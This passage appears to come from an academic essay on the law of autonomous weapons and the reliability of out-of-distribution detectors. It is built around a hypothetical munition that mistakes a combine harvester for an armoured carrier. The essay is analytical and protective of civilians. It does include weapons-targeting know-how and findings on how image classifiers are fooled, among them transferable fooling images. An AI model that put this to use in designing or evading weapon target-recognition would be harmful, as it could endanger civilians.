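On another reading, the clause covers whatever the attacking force as a whole has registered, including through its machines. The readings differ sharply in a case that Schmitt and Thurnher use to argue that human judgement can be less reliable than instruments. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly registered that the aircraft was climbing, but this did not become apparent to the crew, who believed it was descending to attack.

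An OOD alarm fits the cancellation clause badly on either reading, because it indicates that the model's label may be worthless, not that the object is civilian. A new type of enemy vehicle would set off the same alarm. The alarm fits more naturally under the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It does not identify the harvester as a harvester, but it removes the grounds for treating it as an armoured carrier. Verification is then incomplete, and the attack should wait, whoever or whatever receives the alarm.

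The presumption for objects is of limited help because Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. The harvester is such an object, but a weapon that cannot identify it cannot determine whether the presumption applies. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the treaty has no general presumption for objects, but they would generally analyse doubt about objects in the same way as doubt about persons. On that approach, an object of unknown type would also be treated as civilian if the doubt were serious.

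### Judgements the Red Cross reserves for people

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Its best examples are about people. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy may be attacked during the theft. A soldier may be laying down a rifle to surrender or preparing to shoulder it and fire. In each pair, a sensor could record almost the same thing even though the intention and context differ. The ICRC concludes that such assessments cannot be reduced to numerical values coded into a weapon, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

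Objects are easier if they are military by nature, like tanks and warships. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting these. It warns that a weapon meant to strike utility trucks used by soldiers could also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. An OOD detector would not protect those civilians, because it would not flag their truck as unfamiliar.

The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so the commander must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of operation. On this view, activating a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. A commander who launches the munition over farmland would have to find out beforehand whether farm machines can trigger a strike.

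### Why Sari says verification must continue in flight

Sari disagrees with the ICRC about when the legal duty to verify a target can be completed. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. Because the duty applies to a specific object, nobody can complete it when the munition takes off, since the munition has not yet found one.

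He illustrates the division of labour with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars. People decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and load a library of their signals. The weapon finds a radar, matches its signal to the library and dives. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon automatically aborts the attack. The Harpy checks the same signal that makes the object a lawful target, so the check stays close to the legal decision.

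A weapon with learned image recognition is tied less directly to the law, because it classifies objects by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. Sari's example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that learns what its target types look like. The reliability of such a weapon depends on how well the learned features indicate the legally relevant ones. For example, a harvester can have the same outline as an armoured carrier but none of the features that make the carrier a lawful target.

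If the duty to verify lasts until impact, it includes checking during flight, and the designers must decide who or what will do this. Sari concludes that duties arising after launch can be handled in three ways. The weapon can return control to a person with the information they need, do the work itself if it is capable enough, or disengage when the situation exceeds its abilities. The first and last are close to the American rule that a weapon must stop or ask, though Sari derives them from the general law of targeting. He warns that asking slows an attack and that frequent disengagement severely limits a weapon's usefulness.

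He also defends machine thresholds. He argues that a system gives effect to the presumption of civilian status if it withholds fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level, because the rule prescribes what must happen in case of doubt but doesn't specify who must apply it. He treats the acceptability of that level as a question about the quality of the system. He notes that Damian Copeland disagrees, arguing that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" refer to human thinking, so a state may insist that people perform those functions or directly control them.

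Sari's argument is persuasive on the wording, but it assumes that confidence falls when there is no longer good reason for it. In the first worked example, the munition classified the harvester as an armoured carrier with 84% confidence, so a limit of 80% would not have stopped the attack. A confidence limit protects unfamiliar objects only if the system is less confident about them, which engineers have to establish by experiment.

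His main objection to the ICRC's position is that if only people may make the legal determinations, and nobody can make them before the weapon has found its object, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion. Its best reply is that a commander can choose conditions so narrow that everything able to trigger a strike is a lawful target. On a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships, for example, the decision that enemy warships are lawful targets settles the case of each ship.

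That reply fails over farmland, and the ICRC would not allow the launch there because it wants these weapons confined to places without civilians or civilian objects. Sari would allow it if the system could verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm. In the harvester case, they disagree about whether a sufficiently good check in flight can replace the requirement that the area contain no civilians or civilian objects.

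### Wood's objection to the standard

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that critics are wrong to ask the weapon itself to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Rifles and bombs cannot do this, and the law does not require them to. It requires people to direct attacks at military objectives, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. It judges them on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a rule Wood traces to a war crimes trial after the Second World War.

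Wood applies this to a case almost identical to the harvester's. Some anti-tank weapons search for acoustic or seismic signatures and may mistake farm or construction machinery for targets. In his view, this makes some uses of the weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on who is nearby, what else the attacker could use and how much the attack matters.

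Wood's strongest argument compares two ways of attacking an enemy command centre in a city. The centre normally contains five to ten civilians, and its military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside, while an autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake things like brooms for rifles. Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians, even though critics would condemn it for aiming at civilians in error. By the same reasoning, a monitor that catches only half of a weapon's errors is worth having if the alternative is the same weapon without one.

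The comparison fits the munition less well. In Wood's example, a person has chosen a specific building, and the drone's mistakes happen inside it. The munition over the field is given only an area and a list of vehicle types, so determining whether there is any military objective depends on its own recognition.

Wood's argument also depends on errors being predictable. An engineer can work out in advance that a sensor tuned to heavy diesel engines will respond to a combine harvester, but would find it much harder to list the objects that a trained network will mistake for an armoured carrier. Wood accepts that less predictable systems have fewer lawful uses. Using a network without a tested monitor on farmland at harvest time might therefore be unlawful.

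*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a related article, rejects single scores for reliability. It gives the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest but jams more often in a sandy desert, though less so if the marine using it keeps the sand out. Reliability therefore depends on the combination of weapon, place and user. By the same reasoning, a commander would need a monitor's miss rate for the kinds of object in the area where the weapon will fly, and enough training to know when that rate no longer applies.

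### What each view would demand of a monitor

The ICRC holds that self-deactivation mechanisms, sensor-based fuses and future technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. An out-of-distribution detector would presumably count as one of those future features, so a commander could not justify a launch over a working farm by pointing to the detector. The ICRC does treat technical features as relevant when a force chooses between weapons, and it wants users to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. A detector that alerts a person would serve that purpose better than one that aborts silently, although a silent abort would still spare the harvester.

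On Wood's approach, a monitor would mainly serve as evidence. A court would judge the commander's decision partly on test results for the terrain in question, which could count for or against a launch. If the munition had raised forty alarms over the same valley the day before, a commander who sent it back without looking at the recordings could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

A legal duty to fit a monitor is easiest to derive from Schmitt and Thurnher. They read the duty to do everything feasible as requiring full use of sensors that make target identification more reliable, and they consider it unlawful to leave such sensors switched off where civilians may be present. Their reasoning also applies to OOD detectors, although they were not writing about them. A detector can often run on the camera and computer that the munition already has, so cost and weight would rarely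 justify leaving it out. Sari's position supports a similar duty, because he requires a weapon to have the capabilities for whatever tasks its users delegate to it. A munition that has to confirm its own targets among objects nobody has listed seems to need some way of detecting inputs that its model can't handle reliably.

Such a duty would still let a commander refuse a detector that calls off too many justified attacks, because feasibility takes military needs into account. It would also arise only once someone had shown that the detector prevents wrongful attacks on the kinds of object the weapon will meet, because the law does not require anyone to fit a device that does not work.

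## Confidence scores that stay high on unknown images

The cheapest detector uses a number that the munition already computes: the largest of its softmax percentages *p*ᵢ, which engineers call the model's confidence. It can double as a score for familiarity:

$$s(x) = \max_i p_i$$

If *s* falls below a threshold, the software treats the image as unfamiliar. This requires no extra training, second network or examples of unfamiliar objects.

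### The baseline of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this detector on images, text and speech. Later researchers adopted it as the baseline for new methods to beat. One network sorted small colour photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a public dataset. When Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed in photographs of scenes, the detector separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95. For a network that read handwritten digits, the detector separated digits from printed characters with an AUROC of 0.85.

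The scores were therefore useful for ranking images, even though their values were misleading. The digit network labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91%. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.90 on this noise, because real digits usually scored even higher. But a rule to reject anything below 80% would have let through more than half of the noise, since the average could not otherwise have reached 91%. A lawyer would be wrong to read "hold fire below 80%" as a strict safeguard for such a network.

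The detector did worst on inputs that resembled the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text, then tested it on tweets and blog posts. The AUROC was 0.80 for the tweets but only 0.61 for the blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper text. The network's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%. A harvester would probably be a similarly hard case for a model trained on armoured vehicles, because it resembles them more than random noise does.

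### Meaningless images with near-certain labels

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that produce high confidence. Their program started with random images and changed them at random. Whenever a changed image scored higher for some class than any earlier image, the program kept it as the best image for that class, whether or not it looked like anything recognizable.

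Within 50 generations, every run of an evolutionary search produced unrecognisable images that a digit-recognition network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The search was less successful against AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, the median confidence was about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. A second version of the search, which produced regular patterns instead of static, reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about as high as the network's confidence on natural photographs.

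Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns the features that separate its classes, not everything that makes up an object. Their "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background but no ball. A classifier also divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to baseballs can be far larger than the part real baseballs occupy. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it is far from every training image.

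These experiments prove that such images exist, but not that a munition would often encounter one by chance, because ordinary objects such as harvesters are not optimised to fool a network. An enemy could try to optimise a pattern, and might not need the munition's own network. AlexNet gave the same label to 21% of the images evolved against another network, GoogLeNet. But the program fed its images directly to the networks, whereas a pattern painted on a vehicle would have to work from many angles and distances.

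### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the structure of ReLU networks, a common type, makes them overconfident on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay positive, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds them up. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input.

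The proof takes an input *x* and multiplies it by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot enter it again. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class *i* is

$$z_i(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_i \cdot x + a_i$$

where *v*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are constants for that region. The class with the largest value of *v*ᵢ · *x* pulls ahead of all others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so its confidence approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical constants *v* in a region.

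Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the constants *a*ᵢ:

| Logits multiplied by | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 87% |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 99.995% |

Between the first row and the last, the input moves further from anything in the training data, but the evidence for the first class does not improve.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range. Hein and colleagues therefore also multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the enlarged values to the valid pixel range, and for each of four ordinarily trained networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. Valid images can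 therefore produce the same overconfidence, though these images were noise, not photographs of unfamiliar machines.

Another design, the radial basis function network, scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that it gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples, so its confidence is low. The section after next covers detectors based on distance.

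### Dividing the logits by a temperature

One fix lowers a network's confidence scores without changing the network itself. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that networks of the time were more confident than accurate, even on familiar images. They sorted predictions into 15 bands by confidence, computed the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. A 110-layer network tested on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points.

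Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers set aside some labelled images, choose the *T* that makes the correct labels for those images most probable overall, and then keep that value fixed. This reduced the gap for the 110-layer network to 1.3 points. The predicted class never changes, because dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

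With *T* = 2, the harvester's logits of 2, 4 and 1 become 1, 2 and 0.5, and the munition's confidence that the harvester is an armoured carrier falls from 84% to 63%. A limit of 80% would now stop the attack. But confidence for a real carrier with logits of 1, 4 and 1 would fall from 91% to 69%, so the limit would stop that attack too. If engineers lowered the limit to 60%, the munition would attack both.

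Temperature scaling brings confidence scores closer to a model's actual accuracy, but does little to improve how well they separate correct labels from wrong ones. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured this separation and found an average AUROC of 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so their method does not account for unknown objects. A manufacturer could truthfully report excellent calibration on tanks, carriers and lorries, but that figure would not measure calibration on harvesters. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also still applies after temperature scaling. With *T* = 5, the logits in the table would have to grow 25 times instead of five times, but confidence would still reach 99.3%.

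ODIN, a detector, combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image that pushes it towards higher confidence, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports that in one comparison ODIN cut the miss rate at the usual threshold (FPR95) from 34.7% to 4.3%. But *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) points out that ODIN's settings were tailored to each source of unfamiliar images. The munition's developers could tailor the settings to harvesters only if they already expected the munition to encounter them.

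### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy score restores it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the quantity

$$-E(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

which is always slightly larger than the largest logit. They flag an image when this "negative energy" falls below a threshold. The score needs no retraining and uses only numbers that the network has already computed.

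Softmax gives the same probabilities for the earlier logits of 4, 6 and 3 as for −6, −4 and −7, but their negative energies are 6.2 and −3.8. Liu and colleagues found a real case of this in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was 1.00 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

They then tested a CIFAR-10 network on six collections of unfamiliar images, including textures, house numbers and scenes. At the usual threshold, the average miss rate was 51% for softmax confidence and 33% for energy. On CIFAR-100 the improvement was much smaller, from 80% to 74%. Energy did worse than softmax confidence on textures, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.885 for the CIFAR-10 network.

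The energy score works if unknown objects produce lower logits overall than familiar ones. Training gives some reason to expect this, because it raises the correct logit on familiar images. But it does not force logits down on images that the network never receives. A harvester with a large box-shaped body and a long tube might match the learned features of a carrier strongly, and its negative energy would then be high. Distance can also defeat the score. Multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the negative energy from 2.4 to 10.0, so an image further from the training data would look more familiar. (If all the logits fall as the image moves away, energy flags it and softmax does not.)

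### Training on examples of outliers

Developers can also show the network unfamiliar images during training and teach it to be unsure about them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this outlier exposure. For each familiar image *x* with label *y* and each outlier *x′*, training tries to minimise

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all *K* classes. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from a huge collection of small pictures from the web, excluding any that also appeared in CIFAR.

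Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy by training the network to give familiar images low energy and outliers high energy. Their comparison on the six collections shows how much the outliers helped:

| Detector | Miss rate, CIFAR-10 | Miss rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51% | 80% |
| ODIN | 36% | 75% |
| Energy | 33% | 74% |
| Softmax with outlier training | 9% | 58% |
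| Energy with outlier training | 3% | 48% |

Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. But even the best detector missed almost half of the unfamiliar images when the network had to distinguish 100 classes.

The choice of outliers matters a great deal. Hendrycks and colleagues found that familiar photographs distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Variety mattered more than quantity. A CIFAR-10 network benefited more from thirty classes of outliers than from ten, but increasing the number to fifty added almost nothing. The outliers did not always have to resemble the test images. A network for house numbers got better at rejecting emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers.

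Results from Hein and colleagues are less encouraging for the harvester. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with smoothed random noise as outliers. Its miss rate on house numbers fell from 78% to 15%, but it stayed at 72% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. Testing only on house numbers would therefore have overstated the method's benefit. A more elaborate version, which searched around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and trained on that, still missed 71% of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

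*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) helps explain why by proving that an ideal network trained with the energy method ranks images exactly as a two-way classifier trained to separate the training images from the chosen outliers would. Outlier training therefore produces a score for whether an image looks more like the training images or the outliers. If the munition's outliers were holiday photographs, an aerial picture of a harvester could easily look more like the training images. Aerial pictures of farm machinery would be better outliers, though they share the weakness of a class named "other".

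Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar limit when they added their fooling images to the training data as an extra class. This reduced the 1,000-class network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88% to 12%, but it did not help the digit network. After 15 rounds of retraining, the program still found new meaningless images that the digit network classified with 99.99% confidence.

### Silent errors in current networks

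Image networks have become much more accurate since 2016, but they still make confident mistakes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, studied errors that go unnoticed because a system automatically accepts any confident prediction. Just before its final step, one of the networks they tested describes each image with 768 numbers, which are then reduced to a single confidence score. The description can therefore change slightly in any of 767 independent directions with almost no effect on confidence, even if the change makes the image unlike anything in the predicted class.

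Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, uses some of this neglected information. It removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, and measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then combines that distance with softmax confidence, using a weight chosen on familiar images. Shin and Kim tested it on five networks with corrupted photographs, drawings and naturally difficult pictures. In 382 of 385 comparisons, it ranked correct predictions above errors at least as well as confidence alone did, and in the other three it was only negligibly worse.

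The gains were small, however. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network whose confidence scores performed worst, and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one of the best. All the objects belonged to classes the networks knew, so the results do not establish how well CANARY would detect a new kind of machine. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class. If the harvester's description falls among those of armoured carriers, neither the confidence score nor CANARY will flag it.

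The same tests show a problem with relying on a single monitor. On the network with 768 numbers, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.774 for catching errors, well below the 0.854 for plain confidence, although Liu and colleagues had found energy better at detecting unfamiliar images. A munition that replaced confidence with energy might therefore catch more harvesters but miss more cases in which it had mistaken a familiar lorry for a carrier.

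### Checking whether a label survives small changes

Another idea is to alter the image slightly and see whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh made six versions of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one brighter, one with more contrast, one with faint noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed. They recorded the share of versions that kept the original label, *S*, and the average change in confidence, *D*, and combined them as

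$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

If five of the six altered harvester images kept the label "armoured carrier" and confidence moved by 6 points on average, *C* would be about 0.89.

Across 16 combinations of network and image collection, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.819 for separating correct labels from errors, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged labels was no better than chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.508. A second check would be most valuable for these predictions, because a weapon with a confidence threshold would act on them.

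Kalita and Singh also proved why the check adds so little. For a label to change, the alteration must move the logits enough to close the gap between the top two classes. If the gap is γ and the total movement of the logits, measured as a straight-line distance, is *d*, a change requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, d$$

The harvester's top two logits are 4 and 2, so its label cannot change unless the logits move by at least 1.4. A large gap usually means both high confidence and a stable label, so the stability check adds little to the confidence score. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar gaps, how far the logits moved barely helped distinguish correct labels from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515).

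The consistency check did help with added noise in photographs and with deliberate attacks, both cases where something had corrupted the confidence score itself. The benefit with noise did not carry over to other kinds of disturbance. When an attacker changed each pixel by at most 2 parts in 255, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the network more confident. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then fooled the network much less often. The check could therefore be worth using where an enemy is likely to tamper with images, even though it is a poor general alarm.

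Stable errors can be very common. On a collection of retinal scans, one network was right only 63% of the time, yet its labels stayed the same after 91% of the small changes. A munition that circles the field would collect many views of the harvester without altering the images, and might label it an armoured carrier in nearly all of them. An operator who saw forty matching labels could take them for forty pieces of evidence, when they might all come from the same mistake.

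## Ensembles of models tested on shifted data

One network may make the same mistake in all forty of its matching labels, so engineers also compare labels from several networks. Training starts from random internal numbers and takes the images in random order, so two training runs on the same images produce different networks. Both fit the training images, but nothing in the training ensures that they give a harvester the same label. If their labels differ, at least one is wrong, and the munition can treat the difference as a warning.

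*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes deep ensembles. To build one, engineers train about five networks of the same design on the full set of images, each starting from different random weights, and average their probabilities. In one test, networks trained on handwritten digits were given letters to classify. The more networks the ensemble had, the more evenly it spread its probabilities over the ten digits, which is the right response to a letter. But the networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Similarly, all the networks in a weapon's ensemble could mislabel a harvester that looks like an armoured carrier.

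### The disagreement formula

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For *M* networks with predictions *p*⁽¹⁾ to *p*⁽ᴹ⁾ and average prediction *p̄*, disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

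$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes this subtraction as standard in OOD detection. Suppose two networks choose between "armoured carrier" and "lorry":

| Network A | Network B | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
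| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

(The first row gives 0.37 because the subtraction comes before the rounding.)

Disagreement is high when the networks contradict each other, but zero when both are evenly split, even though neither has identified the object. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) therefore argues that the formula measures conflict more than ignorance. A munition could cover the evenly split case by also monitoring the entropy of the average prediction, which is 0.69 in both of the first two rows. If the object in the third row is a harvester, neither measure helps, because both networks misclassify it with high confidence and the munition attacks.

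Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, tested how well each part of the formula detects unknown classes. For both CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, they trained networks on seven of the ten classes and used the other three as unfamiliar inputs. The average entropy often detected these better than disagreement did, although disagreement is the part meant to reflect a lack of knowledge. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, both quantities shrank, and disagreement fell to about 20% of the total, so developers who gave the munition a larger network would have to choose a new threshold. Adding more networks to the ensemble raised disagreement's share again and improved detection.

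### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) offered a way to imitate an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on, run the same image through the network many times, each time with different units switched off, and treat the outputs as if they came from different networks. The munition needs to store only one network, but it still needs a separate run for every output.

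Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble imperfectly because all its runs share the same weights. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested it on letters, it still labelled some as digits with high confidence.

### Calibration on damaged images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They damaged the test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths. The damage did not change the correct labels, so these tests are like showing a model a tank at dusk or in smoke, rather than a kind of object missing from its training data, such as a harvester.

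They compared a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten. They also tried variational inference, which learns a range of values for each internal number instead of a single value. Two further methods were versions of dropout and variational inference that change only the last layer and so need less computation. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, across the damaged test sets. A quarter of the sets had a gap at least as large as the "worst quarter" figure.

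| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the images became more damaged. Temperature scaling worked on clean and lightly damaged images but quickly got worse with heavier damage, because engineers choose the temperature on clean images. Ensembles did best under heavy damage, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Changing only the last layer gave little or no improvement over the plain network on CIFAR-10.

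Other methods did better than ensembles in some tests. Variational inference did better on shifted images of digits, though it was hard to get working on larger problems. In a test of predicting ad clicks, Monte Carlo dropout overtook the ensemble on one measure of error once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categories in the data.

A smaller experiment on bacterial DNA is closer to the harvester case because it included unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that also contained 60 others. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

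In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure with a different network. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used only the strongest level of damage, with photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. They added BatchEnsemble, which saves memory by making each member a rescaled copy of one shared network.

| Method | Calibration gap, clean images | Calibration gap, damaged images | Accuracy, damaged images | Miss rate (FPR95), house numbers |
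|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.4 | 32.3 | 56% | 32% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 25.1 | 58% | 32% |
| BatchEnsemble | 3.2 | 30.8 | 55% | 30% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7 | 20.6 | 58% | 20% |

The deep ensemble's calibration gap was about thirty times larger on badly damaged images than on clean ones. The ensemble also failed to flag a fifth of the house numbers as unfamiliar, though they look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble did little better than a single network because its members were nearly identical. Their disagreement on house numbers was 0.01 nats, compared with 0.28 for the deep ensemble.

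Satellite images are closer to what the munition's camera records, but results on them are no better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models under simulated cloud. One had a calibration gap of 40 points both before and after temperature scaling. Ensembles reduced the gap, but it remained large.

### Errors that all the members share

An ensemble can warn about an error only if its members make different errors, but they tend to make the same one because they learn from the same images and usually share a design. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes ReLU networks that learned a simple curve and were then tested outside their training range. All of them continued the curve as a straight line in the same direction. They were badly wrong but largely agreed, and the paper concludes that "their agreement certifies nothing". The same straight-line behaviour makes a single ReLU network overconfident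 far from its training data.

Combining different network designs may not help much. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain scans, any two networks gave the same label to at least 95% of the images. Two networks that were each right 95% of the time and made errors independently would agree on only about 90%. No ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single network, although averaging the networks' probabilities improved calibration.

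How developers train the members also affects how often they make the same mistakes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) of the German Aerospace Center found that networks that had settled on similar solutions agreed on a wrong label more often than networks that had settled on different ones. A developer might save money by adapting five copies of one large pretrained network to recognise armoured vehicles. Those copies would probably share more mistakes than five networks trained from scratch, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that a label is correct.

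*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, disagreement between an ensemble's networks shrinks towards zero as training continues, even though the real uncertainty about the answer stays the same. More data can have a similar effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a detector based on uncertainty about the network's internal numbers got worse at finding unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. Training the munition's networks on another 100,000 pictures of tanks could make them more alike without giving them any information about harvesters.

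### Would one larger network do as well?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four networks with a single network four times as wide. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly identical prediction errors, both on CIFAR-10 and on newly collected photographs of the same classes. They also tended to improve on a small single network for the same images, with their improvements correlated at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new photographs.

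Abe and colleagues then checked whether disagreement between the networks gives any information beyond the uncertainty of the individual networks. They compared familiar and shifted images on which the networks were, on average, equally unsure, and found that disagreement was almost the same for both. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall only because each network was less sure about them.

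The results of Abe and colleagues are compatible with those of Ovadia and colleagues, which had seemed to rule out this explanation because doubling the width of a plain network did not improve its accuracy or calibration on heavily damaged images. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a larger network that was equally accurate, whereas the wider network in the 2019 test never matched the ensemble. Abe and colleagues accept that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

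Their shifted images all showed known classes, so the result does not show how an ensemble would compare with a larger network on harvesters. The experiment by Christensen and colleagues is better evidence on that point because it used held-out classes, and there too average entropy was often the more useful signal.

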